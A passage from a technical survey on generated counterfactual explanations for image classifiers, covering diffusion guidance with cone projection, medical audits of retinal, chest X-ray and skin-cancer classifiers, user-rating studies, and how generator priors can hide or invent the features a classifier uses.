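| Fluid around the lungs | Flip rate | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0.49 |
| | Relative FID | 3.7 | 9.2 | 1 |
| Fluid in the lungs | Flip rate | 0.98 | 0.66 | 0.57 |
| | Relative FID | 1.9 | 5.0 | 1 |

Choosing a method by realism would have meant choosing CycleGAN, the only one that takes no account of the classifier. It had the best realism score for all three findings, but about half of its pictures failed to change the classifier's answer.

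The chest X-ray version also has an extra loss that preserves anatomy and medical devices, so that viewers don't think they are looking at a different patient. An object detector found the pacemaker in 52% of the edited images that should have had one, compared with 40% under a plain pixel loss. For other hardware, the figures were 63% and 32%. But pacemakers are more common in people with heart disease, so a classifier might use them as a shortcut. A generator trained to leave the pacemaker in place would then hide that shortcut.

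### Diffusion guided by a classifier

Every GAN method above requires a generator trained for a narrow set of images, and StylEx and progressive exaggeration need a new one for each classifier. *Diffusion Visual Counterfactual Explanations* (Augustin, Boreiko and colleagues, 2022) introduced DVCE, a method that uses one existing diffusion model to explain many ImageNet classifiers.

The denoising works as in EnergyDPS, the sampling method discussed earlier, but DVCE starts from the photograph. It adds noise up to the halfway point, step 100 of 200, which destroys fine detail and keeps the rough layout, so it needs no inversion. At each denoising step, the method shifts the image in the direction

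$$C_c\,\frac{g_{\text{class}}}{\lVert g_{\text{class}}\rVert} - C_d\,\frac{g_{\text{dist}}}{\lVert g_{\text{dist}}\rVert}.$$

The vector $g_{\text{class}}$ is the gradient of the log-probability of the desired class, and $g_{\text{dist}}$ is the gradient of the $\ell_1$ distance from the original. Augustin and colleagues divided each gradient by its length, which allowed them to use the same weights, $C_c = 0.1$ and $C_d = 0.15$, for different images and classifiers. An earlier method without this step needed new weights for each image.

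With an ordinary classifier, this still produced hardly any visible change. In one example, a ladybird looked almost the same after the edit, but the classifier gave it a 99% probability of being a weevil. An ordinary classifier's gradient consists largely of fine patterns that strongly affect the score but barely affect the appearance, so following it produces an adversarial example. An adversarially robust classifier has a more useful gradient because it is trained on images with small changes designed to fool it. It learns to ignore such changes, so only larger, more visible ones can move its score. It is also less accurate. Väth and colleagues report that the robust network in DVCE classifies 57.9% of ImageNet images correctly, compared with 87.8% for the best ordinary network they tested.

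Augustin and colleagues combined the two. Let $v$ be the gradient of the classifier they want to explain and $r$ the gradient of the robust one. They replace $v$ with the direction closest to $r$ that is still within 30 degrees of $v$. They call this cone projection. If $r$ lies outside the cone, the new direction is

$$u = \cos 30^\circ\,\frac{v}{\lVert v\rVert} + \sin 30^\circ\,\frac{r_\perp}{\lVert r_\perp\rVert} \approx 0.87\,\frac{v}{\lVert v\rVert} + 0.5\,\frac{r_\perp}{\lVert r_\perp\rVert},$$

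where $r_\perp$ is the part of $r$ that is perpendicular to $v$. A small enough step along $u$ always raises the score of the classifier under study. The edited photographs became convincing, with clear features of the new class.

But it is unclear which classifier these features describe. Guidance by $v$ alone produces almost no visible change, so most of the visible change probably comes from $r_\perp$, which belongs to the robust classifier. Augustin and colleagues argue that class information should ideally come only from the classifier under study, so they chose a diffusion model trained without labels. Cone projection, however, adds a second classifier that was trained with labels.

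Väth and colleagues measured DVCE's flip rates with cone projection on seven classifiers. AlexNet, the oldest of the trained ImageNet networks, and the classifier that came with the diffusion model tied for the highest rate, 0.99. Two networks much more accurate than AlexNet reached 0.95 and 0.90, and the robust network reached 0.84. A high flip rate may therefore only mean that a classifier is easy to push across the boundary. The seventh classifier, an AlexNet with random weights, had a flip rate of zero. Even for this network, half of a unit step in $u$ would come from the robust network, so the edit could contain meaningful features that the random AlexNet had never learned.

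Medical images show the same dependence. *Generating Realistic Counterfactuals for Retinal Fundus and OCT Images using Diffusion Models* (2023) describes edits in both directions between images of healthy eyes and images of eyes with diabetic retinopathy, a disease that leaves lesions on the retina. With an ordinary classifier as the guide, the lesions added to healthy eyes were hardly noticeable. Robust gradients or cone projection gave more realistic lesions. But the diffusion model removed existing lesions even with the ordinary classifier. A model that has learned what retinas usually look like may remove a lesion with little guidance from the classifier, so a removed lesion is weaker evidence about the classifier than an added one.

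### Newer methods

Many later methods are designed to work without the robust classifier. One of them, ACE, passes the classifier's gradient through a cycle of adding and removing noise, which filters out adversarial patterns. *From Visual Explanations to Counterfactual Explanations with Latent Diffusion* (2025) first uses a saliency method to find the region that matters, then prunes the classifier's gradient and makes the edit with a diffusion model that works on compressed images. The paper reports better results than earlier methods on ImageNet and on photographs of celebrities, without using a robust classifier. Restricting the edit to a region keeps the rest of the image intact but makes the result depend on the saliency map. *FiRe* (2026) raises a related concern about an earlier method with fixed regions, since the relevant evidence may move as the image changes. Some newer methods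 recompute the region from the classifier's gradient during the edit.

Jeanneret, Simon and Jurie (2023), in *Text-to-Image Models for Counterfactual Explanations*, use only images and the classifier's predictions, not its gradients, so their method works even when the classifier's weights are secret. They teach Stable Diffusion one new "word" for the general look of the images and one for each class, learned from the images the classifier assigns to that class. They then regenerate an image with the word for the other class. However, the word for a class may capture anything those images have in common, whether or not the classifier uses it.

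In 2026 several groups replaced the gradual removal of noise with flow matching, which trains a network to carry images along smooth paths from one distribution to another. *CounterFlow* and *CLEAR* both do this, and *CLEAR* also aims to preserve the parts of the image that should not change.

Measurements from this period show that realism tends to fall as flip rate rises. *Concept-based Visual Counterfactual Explanations with Diffusion Models* (2026) compares its method with a baseline called L-DVCE at different editing strengths. As the baseline's flip rate approached 100%, its sFID, a variant of FID, rose above 24, and smiles acquired glowing teeth. The new method kept a low sFID at full strength and had a smaller reconstruction error at every flip rate. Comparing methods across a range of editing strengths is more informative than comparing them at a single setting, because almost any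 method can improve its flip rate or its realism by worsening the other.

*Counterfactual Visual Explanation via Causally-Guided Adversarial Steering* (2025) reports the highest flip rates among the methods it compares, with smaller perceptual changes. It also argues that small gains in closeness or realism matter little if the classifier has little confidence in the new class after the edit. Such cases would show up in the average confidence in the new class, which *DocVCE* reports alongside the flip rate.

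The published figures don't show which of these methods is best, because the papers compute the same scores differently. *Causally-Guided Adversarial Steering* copies some of its competitors' results from the original papers and leaves gaps where they reported nothing. *CounterFlow* gives separate FID values for the old and the new class, so an unchanged image no longer gets a perfect result on both. But for handwritten digits it computes FID from the activations of the classifier used throughout its experiments, so a pattern that affects this classifier can also affect the realism score. *CounterFlow* recommends comparing methods only within the same evaluation and not relying on the absolute numbers.

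## What generated images have shown about medical classifiers

Medicine is the main application of generated explanations, partly because heatmaps are often of little use there. DeGrave, Cai and colleagues give the example of skin lesions in *Dissection of medical AI reasoning processes via physician and generative-AI collaboration*. Dermatologists look for signs such as several colours of pigment or an irregular pigment network, which can occupy the same pixels, so a heatmap that marks the lesion doesn't show which sign the classifier used. Similarly, a heatmap that marks a vein in the retina doesn't show that the classifier responds to the vein's width.

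Medical datasets also contain many confounders, because hospitals often examine their sickest patients with different machines and in different positions from everyone else. Some classifiers predict things that no doctor can see, such as a patient's sex from a photograph of the retina. When such a classifier succeeds, nobody knows in advance whether it is using a feature of the body or a difference in how the photographs were taken.

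Finally, a doctor can name what has changed in an edited image. This is an advantage over pictures of abstract textures, but doctors are experts in disease, not in what the classifier computes.

### Shortcuts in COVID-19 classifiers

In 2020 many groups trained classifiers to detect COVID-19 in chest X-rays. They often took the positive images from one collection and the negative ones from another, so any difference between the collections could predict the label. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (*AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, 2021) trained classifiers on such data and found that these classifiers did much worse on X-rays from other hospitals.

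To find out why, DeGrave, Janizek and Lee used saliency maps and a CycleGAN that translated X-rays from one class to the other. The translated X-rays had changes in the lungs, but also near the edges of the image and in the letters that mark the patient's left or right side. A CycleGAN doesn't use the classifier, so these changes only show how the two sets of images differ, and the classifier might have ignored the letters. So they also altered real X-rays by hand, for example by swapping the letters between positive and negative images, and found that this affected the classifier's scores. This step didn't involve a generator, so it is direct evidence that the classifier used the letters.

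### Eight predictions from eyes and chests

*Using generative AI to investigate medical imagery models and datasets* (Lang, Yaya-Stupp and colleagues, 2023) applied StylEx to eight medical predictions. StylEx finds individual generator coordinates that affect a classifier's score. The study used 119,092 photographs of the retina from volunteers in the United Kingdom, 151,267 photographs of the front of the eye from diabetic patients in Los Angeles, and two sets of chest X-rays, one of 282,604 images from India and the United States and one of 162,639 images from a Boston hospital.

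They intended to study only classifiers with an AUC above roughly 80%, because there is little to explain about a classifier that has learned little. But four of the eight classifiers fell below this level, two of them at about 70%. The table lists the features they discuss for each classifier. HbA1c is a blood test for average blood sugar.

| Prediction | AUC | Changes that raised the predicted probability | Experts' interpretation |
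|---|---|---|---|
| Cataract (front of eye) | 87.3% | Spokes in the lens; dimmer red reflection from the back of the eye | Known signs |
| Low haemoglobin (front of eye) | 79.1% | Less prominent blood vessels in the white of the eye | Known sign |
| | | Thicker, denser eyeliner | Confounder |
| High HbA1c (front of eye) | 70.2% | Paler eyelid margin | New hypothesis |
| | | Thinner corneal arcus, a pale ring around the iris | Effect of who was in the dataset |
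| Smoker (retina) | 70.8% | Wider veins | Known association |
| High blood pressure (retina) | 77.8% | Narrower small arteries | Known association |
| Male sex (retina) | 93.9% | More visible vessels in the layer behind the retina | Opposite of earlier research |
| Abnormal chest X-ray | 96.9% | Larger left ventricle; wider space between the lungs or more prominent aorta | Known signs |
| | | Different exposure | Probable confounder |
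| Black race (chest X-ray) | 96.1% | More conspicuous bones | Cause unclear |
| | | Smaller upper lungs; lower collarbones | Probable confounders |

To find these features, Lang and colleagues moved each style coordinate up and down by four standard deviations in 1,000 images. They kept a coordinate if it changed the predicted probability by more than 0.15, in a consistent direction, in a large enough share of the images, usually about 10%. They adjusted the cut-off by hand to leave about ten coordinates for each classifier. Four standard deviations is far beyond what most real images show, so a feature that passed this test may have a much smaller effect on the classifier's predictions for ordinary patients.

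The known signs act as positive controls. If the method had not found the spokes of a cataract, there would be little reason to trust it on harder tasks. Research on real patients had already linked these signs to the conditions, and the classifier's output changed when the generator added them. The new hypotheses lack this support from patient research. A paler eyelid margin raised the HbA1c prediction, and the experts suggested that the paleness reflects disease of the eyelid's oil glands, which is more common in people with diabetes. But they did not measure eyelids in real photographs to see whether paler margins are associated with high blood sugar.

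The hypothesis is that patients' eyelids are paler and that the classifier uses this paleness. Measuring real eyelids at another clinic could confirm the first part but not the second. To test the second, one could lighten the eyelid margin in real photographs without a generator and run the classifier on the edited photographs.

### What the expert panel contributed

Lang and colleagues had a panel of clinicians, machine learning engineers and social scientists interpret the features. An ophthalmologist covered the eye images, and a cardiothoracic radiologist covered the chest X-rays. The panel saw five animated examples of each feature, along with the changes in the prediction. The clinicians first described what was changing, and the social scientists then added their interpretations. All the experts reviewed the notes independently before discussing them.

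The eyeliner feature shows why a mixed panel was useful. The engineers described it as eye makeup. The medical expert pointed out that women wear makeup more often and have lower haemoglobin on average, so the classifier could be using makeup as a sign of sex. Lang and colleagues had also trained the classifier to predict sex, so they could check part of this explanation. The eyeliner change also raised the predicted probability that the patient was female.

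Before they knew which way the corneal arcus affected the prediction, the medical experts reasoned that a thicker ring should raise the predicted HbA1c, because arcus is more common in older people, whose blood sugar control tends to be worse. A thicker ring actually lowered the prediction. The panel then looked at the source of the photographs, a screening programme that referred patients with serious diabetic eye disease elsewhere. The older patients who remained were therefore unusually healthy. Plots of HbA1c and eye disease against age in the dataset supported this explanation.

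The collarbones were harder to explain. They appear higher in X-rays taken from front to back, which hospitals often take at the bedside of very ill patients. Since Black patients in the United States are hospitalised at higher rates, the panel expected higher collarbones to raise the predicted probability that a patient was Black, but higher collarbones lowered it. In this dataset, front-to-back images made up 68.9% of the X-rays of Black patients and 75.9% of those of White patients, which would fit this result, but the panel still considered the question open.

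These two cases show that experts can easily find a medical reason for a result, and that the same reason may fit the opposite result equally well. The plots and the counts of X-ray views are stronger evidence than the initial explanations because they could have come out differently. The exposure feature is even less certain because the paper describes it inconsistently. According to the results section, darker, overexposed X-rays raise the abnormality score, but according to the abstract and discussion, underexposed ones raise it.

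The list of features is also not a representative sample of what the classifiers use. Lang and colleagues first discarded 2,048 of the generator's 5,952 style coordinates because those coordinates tended to make coarse and often unrealistic changes. The panel did not have time to discuss all the remaining features, so one expert in each field chose among them, using criteria that included how clear the change was and whether it looked physiologically plausible. This selection probably favoured known signs over artefacts. In some cases the experts could see a change but could not describe or explain it.

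Lang and colleagues present the results as hypotheses and emphasise that their method does not establish causes. They recommend it for studying models and datasets, not for explaining individual decisions in a clinic.

### An audit of skin cancer classifiers

The dermatology audit by DeGrave and colleagues, posted in May 2023, gave the experts less room to fit their interpretations to the classifier's answers. It examined five classifiers that separate melanoma from harmless lesions or, more broadly, malignant lesions from benign ones:

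- DeepDerm, a reproduction of a well-known academic classifier
- ModelDerm, an academic classifier whose later version received approval for use in Europe
- Scanoma and Smart Skin Cancer Detection, two smartphone apps
- SIIM-ISIC, a classifier modelled on the winner of a 2020 competition

Developers of some other classifiers declined to share their complete models. None of the five classifiers performed satisfactorily on a set of images that had not been used to train any of them.

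DeGrave and colleagues trained two generators for each classifier, ten in total: one on images taken through a dermatoscope (a magnifying instrument) and one on ordinary clinical photographs. They adapted progressive exaggeration, in which the generator edits an image so that the classifier gives it a requested score. The original version could also change things that had no effect on the classifier, so they modified the training to discourage this.

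The researchers made two edits of each image, one that the classifier scored as benign and one that it scored as malignant, and compared the edits with each other instead of with the original. If a generator always smooths the skin a little, the smoothing appears in both edits and cancels out. However, the comparison doesn't remove changes that the generator makes in only one direction, such as darkening the background whenever it draws a malignant lesion.

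Two dermatologists independently examined the pairs in random order, without knowing which edit the classifier had labeled malignant. For each pair, they first judged which image looked more like melanoma, then recorded every difference they could see. They examined thousands of edited images in total.

Darker pigment was the most common difference for every classifier and both types of image, and appeared in most pairs. It usually raised the malignancy score, and dermatologists also treat it as a sign of malignancy. The only exception was ModelDerm on dermatoscope images, which it was never trained on. DeepDerm and the two apps also responded to irregular pigment networks in dermatoscope images, another sign that dermatologists use. But the audit found potentially undesirable influences that no one had reported before, including the texture of the skin around the lesion and the colour balance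 of the photograph.

The dermatologists did not know the classifier's answers, so they could not adjust their descriptions to match them. The counts still depend on what people notice, and DeGrave and colleagues caution that a subtle change may greatly affect the score yet rarely appear in the dermatologists' notes. A feature's frequency also depends on how many images it is relevant to and on which changes the generator makes easily. The results also exclude edits that failed to produce the desired score or had visible artefacts.

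Colour balance would be easy to check without a generator, by shifting the colours of real photographs by a known amount and running the classifier on them again. Background skin texture would be harder to alter without changing something else. A version of the audit appeared in a journal in December 2023 as *Auditing the inference processes of medical-image classifiers by leveraging generative AI*.

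### Retina, brain and tissue studies from 2025 and 2026

Newer medical studies mostly use diffusion models, which produce more realistic pictures. *Development and validation of an AI algorithm*, published in 2025, continues the work on retinal images described earlier. In its user study, ophthalmologists and AI researchers could hardly distinguish the diffusion model's edits from real images. Edits made with an earlier method were more easily told apart from real images.

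This confirms that the edits are realistic, which matters if doctors are to read them as they would ordinary scans, but it does not show that the edits are faithful. The classifiers were also robust ones, so the findings may not apply to the ordinary classifiers most groups train.

*Counterfactual Diffusion Models Provide Interpretable Explanations of Artificial Intelligence Models in Pathology* (Žigutytė, Lenz and colleagues, 2026) edits small patches of microscope images until the classifier's answer changes. Pathologists examined the edited patches, and the evaluation also included cell measurements. Measurements improve on impressions alone because a pathologist who expects larger nuclei may see them in a doubtful image. But they only show what the generator changed. If nuclei grew and the tissue also became darker, the classifier may have responded only to the darkness. Checking this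 requires images in which only one of these properties changes.

Brain scans allow a different check because researchers often scan patients with suspected Alzheimer's disease repeatedly over several years. They can edit an early scan to show the disease and compare the result with the patient's later scan. *Deep learning interpretability in neuroimaging* (Rahman, Calhoun and Plis, 2026) reviews about 409 neuroimaging studies from 2017 to 2025, including some that used counterfactual images. In one of these, researchers compared the edits with known patterns of disease.

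A good match between a generated image and the patient's later scan shows that the generator has learned how the disease changes the brain, but the classifier may not have learned this. For example, patients with dementia might move more in the scanner, and a classifier might detect only the resulting blur. A generator trained on the same scans might add both blur and shrinkage to raise the classifier's score. The shrinkage would match the patient's later scan even though the classifier did not use it. Rahman and colleagues warn more generally that neuroimaging researchers often choose an explanation method without considering its limitations.

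### Cycle-consistent activation maximisation

Many medical studies ask people to rate the explanations. In *Explaining Clinical Decision Support Systems in Medical Imaging using Cycle-Consistent Activation Maximization* (2020), Katzmann, Taubmann and colleagues describe one such study in unusual detail. They wanted a method that works with hundreds of images, because earlier GAN methods had used tens of thousands.

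They trained two generators for each classifier. $G^+$ edits an image $x$ to raise the predicted probability of a malignant lesion, and $G^-$ edits it to lower that probability. The training loss for $G^+$ has four parts:

$$L = L_{\text{class}} + L_{\text{similar}} + L_{\text{real}} + L_{\text{cycle}}$$

The first term penalizes edited images that the classifier does not give the desired label, and the second penalizes large changes to the image. The third is an ordinary GAN loss. The fourth penalizes differences between the original image $x$ and $G^-(G^+(x))$, which discourages irreversible edits, as the corresponding penalty in progressive exaggeration does. The loss for $G^-$ has the same form with the opposite label. Neither generator receives the images' true labels.

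The two edits are then combined into a heatmap. With the simplest measure of difference, its value at each pixel is

$$R = |G^-(x) - x| - |G^+(x) - x|.$$

If a pixel has to change a lot to make the image look benign but only a little to make it look malignant, $R$ is positive and the pixel counts as evidence of malignancy.

This formula can hide a feature that the classifier uses. Suppose $G^+$ raises a pixel's brightness from 0.5 to 0.7, while $G^-$ lowers it from 0.5 to 0.3. The classifier evidently responds to the brightness, but $R = 0.2 - 0.2 = 0$, so the heatmap leaves the pixel blank. In an earlier version of the paper, Katzmann and colleagues defined the map as $G^+(x) - G^-(x)$, which would give 0.4. The heatmap also lacks the main advantage of an edited image, because it shows where the pixels changed but not what they changed into.

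They tested the method on 772 lung lesions from CT scans, at 64 by 64 pixels, and 780 breast ultrasound images, at only 28 by 28 pixels. The lung classifier had an AUC of 0.81 and the breast classifier had an AUC of 0.82, but the breast classifier correctly identified only 47.7% of the negative cases in the test set. On the lung test images, the average predicted probability of malignancy was 0.47 before editing, 0.82 after $G^+$ and 0.29 after $G^-$. On the breast images, it was 0.66, 0.87 and 0.34. These changes, like a flip rate, are the study's most direct evidence about faithfulness.

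### What the raters preferred

Eight engineers who had developed medical algorithms for an average of 6.5 years rated the lung heatmaps. Each saw 24 lesions with heatmaps from four methods in random order. They answered three questions on a scale from −4 to 4: whether the heatmap looked reasonable at a glance, made sense for the task and looked good. Eleven people with experience in processing or assessing medical images rated the breast heatmaps online.

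| Images and method | Reasonable at a glance | Makes sense | Looks good |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lung, Katzmann and colleagues | 1.92 | 1.76 | 1.04 |
| Lung, DeepTaylor | −1.52 | −1.72 | −0.85 |
| Lung, DeepSHAP | −1.56 | −1.54 | −2.02 |
| Lung, LRP | −2.53 | −2.57 | −2.16 |
| Breast, Katzmann and colleagues | 1.45 | 1.33 | 1.72 |
| Breast, DeepTaylor | 0.91 | 0.90 | 0.75 |
| Breast, DeepSHAP | −1.77 | −1.95 | −1.42 |
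| Breast, LRP | −1.41 | −1.63 | −1.19 |

The other three methods make saliency maps by tracing the classifier's output back to the pixels. The new method had the highest averages for both kinds of image. Its lead over DeepTaylor was not statistically significant for the appearance of the lung heatmaps or for any of the three questions about the breast heatmaps. DeepTaylor came first in a similar test with photographs of cats and dogs, scoring 1.91 at a glance to the new method's 0.67.

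The answers to the three questions were closely related. In the lung study, the correlations between them ranged from 0.69 to 0.86, and a single underlying score accounted for 84.6% of the variation. Katzmann and colleagues conclude that these qualities go together and that explanation methods should aim for all of them. But the raters may have formed one overall impression and used it to answer all three. In that case, their answers about whether a heatmap makes sense would contain little information beyond whether they liked it.

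The study also used only images that the classifier labelled correctly, to avoid confusing the classifier's errors with errors in the explanation. This is reasonable for comparing heatmaps, but it leaves out the misclassified images, for which a doctor most needs an explanation.

### Confidence in right and wrong predictions

Cohen, Brooks and colleagues (2021), in *Gifsplanation via Latent Shift*, included the wrong predictions. Their method uses an autoencoder, a network that compresses an X-ray into a code $z$ and reconstructs it with a decoder $D$. It computes the gradient of the classifier's output $f$ once and shifts the code along it by different amounts:

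$$z_\lambda = z + \lambda\,\frac{\partial f(D(z))}{\partial z}$$

The decoded images form a short animation in which the features behind the prediction become stronger or weaker. The autoencoder needs no adversarial training and can work with several classifiers.

Two radiologists assessed 240 positive predictions, half of which were wrong. They rated their confidence in each prediction on a five-point scale, with ordinary saliency maps and with the animations. Compared with saliency maps, the animations raised average confidence in correct predictions by a statistically significant 0.15 points (p = 0.01). Confidence in wrong predictions rose by 0.04 points, which was not significant (p = 0.57).

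This is the desired pattern, since an explanation should increase trust mainly when the classifier is right. But the effect is small, and a significant increase in one group and a non-significant increase in the other do not establish that the groups differ. Two radiologists each rated 120 predictions of each kind, giving 240 ratings per group. If we treat the ratings as independent, the reported standard deviations of 0.95 and 1.06 give the 0.11-point difference a standard error of about 0.09, so the difference could easily be due to chance.

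Other studies measured how people felt about the explanations. *A Survey on Human-Centered Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* (2025) includes an experiment that tested the chest X-ray version of progressive exaggeration by Singla and colleagues. Twelve radiology residents rated how well explanations justified the decision and preserved the patient's identity, as well as their understandability, visual quality and overall helpfulness. The edited images made by progressive exaggeration were the only type of explanation that significantly improved the residents' self-reported understanding compared with no explanation.

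*GANterfactual* (Mertes, Huber and colleagues, 2022) tested edited chest X-rays on people without medical training. Participants who saw the edits were more satisfied with the explanations, trusted the classifier more and predicted its answers more accurately than those who saw heatmaps. The predictions are more informative than the ratings because participants could get them wrong. But if a pneumonia classifier is usually right, a person may predict its answers correctly just by learning what pneumonia looks like.

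Trust is not in itself a good outcome. *Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays* cites earlier research in which explanations made people trust and rely on advice more, even when the advice was wrong.

### Why preference is not evidence of faithfulness

Suppose two classifiers detect an enlarged heart. Classifier A measures the heart's width, while classifier B detects the word "PORTABLE" in the corner of the X-ray, which is associated with severe illness because very ill patients are often X-rayed in bed. Large hearts and the word often appear together in the generator's training images, so the generator draws a larger heart and adds the word when it is used to raise either classifier's score.

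A radiologist who sees these edits will probably notice the heart and approve of both explanations, although the approval is justified only for A. Suppose a better method changes only the word in the corner for classifier B. This explanation is faithful, but the radiologist may well call it meaningless because the word has nothing to do with the heart. Choosing the method with the higher ratings would then mean choosing the one that hides the shortcut.

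The ratings can't distinguish between these cases because they depend on the picture and what the radiologist knows about hearts, not on how the classifier computes its score. Even if the radiologist sees the score change from 0.1 to 0.9, several things in the picture have changed, and any of them could be responsible. More raters would make the average rating more precise but wouldn't solve this problem.

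Experts' observations are most informative when they are unexpected. The experts had no medical reason to expect the eyeliner or the background skin texture, so these observations are unlikely to be wishful thinking. Both could still be side effects of the generator, but they are specific enough to test on real photographs.

A user study can provide evidence of faithfulness if the researchers already know what the classifier relies on. They can train one classifier with a deliberate shortcut and another without it, then test whether people can tell from the explanations which one uses the shortcut. Singla and colleagues did something similar with their biased smile classifier, and most viewers missed the bias even though the edited images contained evidence of it.

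## Separating what the generator adds from what the classifier uses

Suppose an edited chest X-ray contains a new lesion and a new chest tube, and the classifier gives it a much higher disease score than the original. The lesion or the tube could have raised the score, and either could be there only because the generator tends to draw the two together. We can't tell by looking at the image, because a good generator draws a plausible picture for almost any target, including a classifier that has learned to use the wrong features.

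Further experiments can often separate the classifier's contribution to a picture from that of a learned prior, because the classifier can score any image, including images that no generator made. Fel and colleagues, who developed MACO, consider this separation impossible, and Görgün, Schiele and Fischer (2025) make the same complaint in *VITAL*. They are right when the picture is the only evidence.

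### Objects that the generator leaves out

In *Seeing What a GAN Cannot Generate*, Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2019) looked for omissions in GANs trained on photographs of bedrooms and churches. They used a separate network to label every pixel in 10,000 generated and 10,000 real pictures as one of 336 kinds of object, then compared the average area of each kind. The church generator drew too few people, cars and fences. StyleGAN, the best of three bedroom generators, drew too few doors, wardrobes and people.

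They summarised the mismatch by applying the FID formula to the object areas instead of network activations. The resulting distance from real bedrooms was 428.4 for the worst generator and 22.6 for StyleGAN, compared with 5.57 between two random samples of real bedrooms.

The omissions are easy to overlook because the generators drew scenes as if nobody were in them, rather than drawing people badly. Rarity does not fully explain the omissions, since the church generator neglected people even though its training photographs contained more people than fountains. The training method also matters. *Diverse Image Generation via Self-Conditioned GANs* (2020) reports that an ordinary GAN struggled to reconstruct most of its own training photographs, while a modified one recovered more of the cars, buildings and indoor objects. These generators are old, and newer ones need their own checks, but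 *Generative Adversarial Networks with Limited Data* (2025) still describes the missing people and fences as systematic omissions.

If a classifier relies on a feature that the generator never draws, guidance cannot make that feature appear, as with the bold stripes in the earlier sampling example. Sometimes the omission is noticeable, as when edits from StylEx's ordinary generator never changed the retinal classifier's prediction. But if the classifier uses both a missing feature and an available one, the search raises the score with the available feature, and the explanation looks complete even though it omits the other.

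### Errors in copying the original

Editing a real image starts with inversion, a search for a code that makes the generator reproduce the image. This step adds another source of error. If the copy lacks an object, the generator may be unable to draw it, or the search may have failed to find the right code. Bau and colleagues first tried inversion on generated images, for which a perfect code exists. With a 15-layer GAN, the usual methods still produced poor copies, so it would have been hard to tell whether a poor copy of a photograph was due to the generator or the search.

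They solved this by inverting only the later layers of the generator. These layers can produce every image that the whole generator can, and more, so if they cannot reproduce an object, the whole generator cannot either. On generated images, this easier inversion was more than 99% accurate, so large errors on real photographs probably reflect the generator's limits. However, a good copy from the later layers does not prove that the whole generator could have made it.

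The copies sometimes replaced objects instead of dropping them. The bedroom generator turned a dining table with a white tablecloth into something like a bed with a white sheet.

Inversion errors can hide a shortcut. Suppose a classifier gives an X-ray a high score because of a chest tube, but the generator's copy leaves the tube out. The edited image will lack the tube too, so comparing it with the copy, which is otherwise the right procedure, can't show that the classifier relies on it. Scoring the copy helps detect the loss. If the original scores 0.90 and the copy 0.55, a large part of the score came from something the copy has lost. Forcing the two scores to match, as medXGAN does, is of limited help here because the search may make up the difference with another feature.

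### Features that change together

When the same numbers in a latent code control both the lesion and the tube, the tube appears with the lesion whether or not the classifier uses the tube. The second pixel in the earlier two-pixel example is a similar case.

Real photographs have a related problem. Görgün and colleagues show a unit that responds to animals' ears. In the same photographs, some channels in an earlier layer respond strongly to the background, although the background has little effect on the ear unit. An explanation based only on strong activations would therefore include the background. With real photographs, one can search for an ear against a different background, but a generator may not produce such an image.

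### Tumours that appear and disappear

Some generators change the medical content of an image even without a classifier to guide them. *Distribution Matching Losses Can Hallucinate Features in Medical Image Translation* (Cohen, Luck and Honari, 2018) trained networks to convert one type of brain MRI scan (Flair) into another (T1). The conversion should leave any tumour unchanged, but a GAN loss rewards scans for resembling the target collection, which may contain more or fewer tumours than the source collection.

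They used 1,700 image slices from a synthetic dataset, half of them with tumours, and kept 300 for testing. They varied the share of target scans with tumours from 0% to 100% in steps of ten points and trained three types of model at each share, making 33 models in all.

CycleGAN, which learns from two collections of unmatched images, changed the diagnoses most. It removed tumours when its target collection held only healthy scans, and added them to healthy brains when the collection held only tumour scans. As the share of tumour scans in the target collection rose, a separate classifier labelled a larger share of the converted scans as tumours. That classifier was only 80% accurate, but the published pictures also show the tumours growing.

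CycleGAN's training penalises conversions that it cannot reverse, which should preserve the tumour. But the network can encode the information needed for the return conversion in details that people don't notice. The reversibility losses in progressive exaggeration and in Katzmann and colleagues' method may have the same weakness.

A GAN trained on matched pairs of scans kept the diagnoses steadier, though the tumours in its images also tended to grow as tumours became more common in the training data. A network trained only to match each pixel, without a GAN loss, showed the least bias. It failed mainly when it had to convert scans with tumours after training only on scans without them.

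Many methods that explain a classifier by editing images use the same kind of loss as methods that convert between scan types. Suppose 40% of patients with a disease have chest tubes and only 5% of healthy patients do. A generator trained to make X-rays resemble those of the diseased patients can then reduce its GAN loss by adding tubes, whether or not the classifier uses them. *Data synthesis and adversarial networks* (2021), a review of cancer imaging, suggests an additional loss that makes the generator reproduce marked regions correctly. This can keep the generator from altering an outlined tumour, but it doesn't cover confounders that nobody has thought to mark.

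### Settings chosen for their looks

Nguyen and colleagues chose DGN-AM's settings by the quality of the pictures. Someone who tries twenty settings and keeps the one that produces the most convincing dog is partly selecting for what the generator has learned about dogs. The picture's quality is then no evidence that the classifier has learned to represent dogs well.

The bias also favors natural-looking pictures over pictures with higher class scores. Fel and colleagues used activations in the network's intermediate layers to measure how far MACO's pictures lie from real photographs of the same class. With all of MACO's components, the average distance was 572 and the average class score was 5.1. When they removed a transparency mask, random cropping and added noise, the distance rose to 707 and the class score to 11.7.

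Researchers can choose the settings using a few units, then keep them fixed for the units of interest. This stops them from adjusting each picture until it shows what they expected, but it does not remove the bias towards realism.

### Networks trained on altered photographs

Nguyen and colleagues tested how far the general objection applies to DGN-AM. They trained three networks with CaffeNet's architecture, each on 2,000 classes, 1,000 of ordinary ImageNet photographs and 1,000 of altered ones. For one network they cut the photographs into quarters and rejoined the quarters in random order, for another they swapped the colour channels, and for the third they blurred the photographs.

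They then ran DGN-AM on both groups of classes with the same generator as before. For the ordinary classes, the pictures often showed coherent objects with natural colours and sharp detail. For the altered classes, they showed cut-up objects, swapped colours or washed-out detail, depending on the network.

This is good evidence that the prior does not fully determine the pictures. The ordinary and altered classes belong to the same network and were visualized with the same generator and search method, so the difference must come from what the units learned. Nguyen and colleagues add in their 2019 survey that the generator could produce a surprisingly wide range of images, including unrealistic ones. A generator limited to natural scenes would have failed this test.

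But the alterations were about as easy to detect as possible. Each one affected the whole picture and every photograph in its class. The networks had to distinguish ordinary photographs of an object from altered photographs of the same object, so the alteration was the only systematic difference between them. A medical classifier that uses a scanner mark can usually use signs of disease too, and the mark may cover only a few dozen pixels.

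The test also doesn't cover units whose responses don't depend on a property. If a network were trained to recognise goldfish in randomly varying colours, nothing in its training would favour orange. The generator would probably still draw an orange goldfish, because the picture needs some colour and most goldfish in the generator's training images were orange. A viewer would wrongly conclude that the unit responds to orange. The experiment shows that strong preferences can override the generator's prior, but not that everything in a picture reflects a preference.

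### Whole buses and rare views

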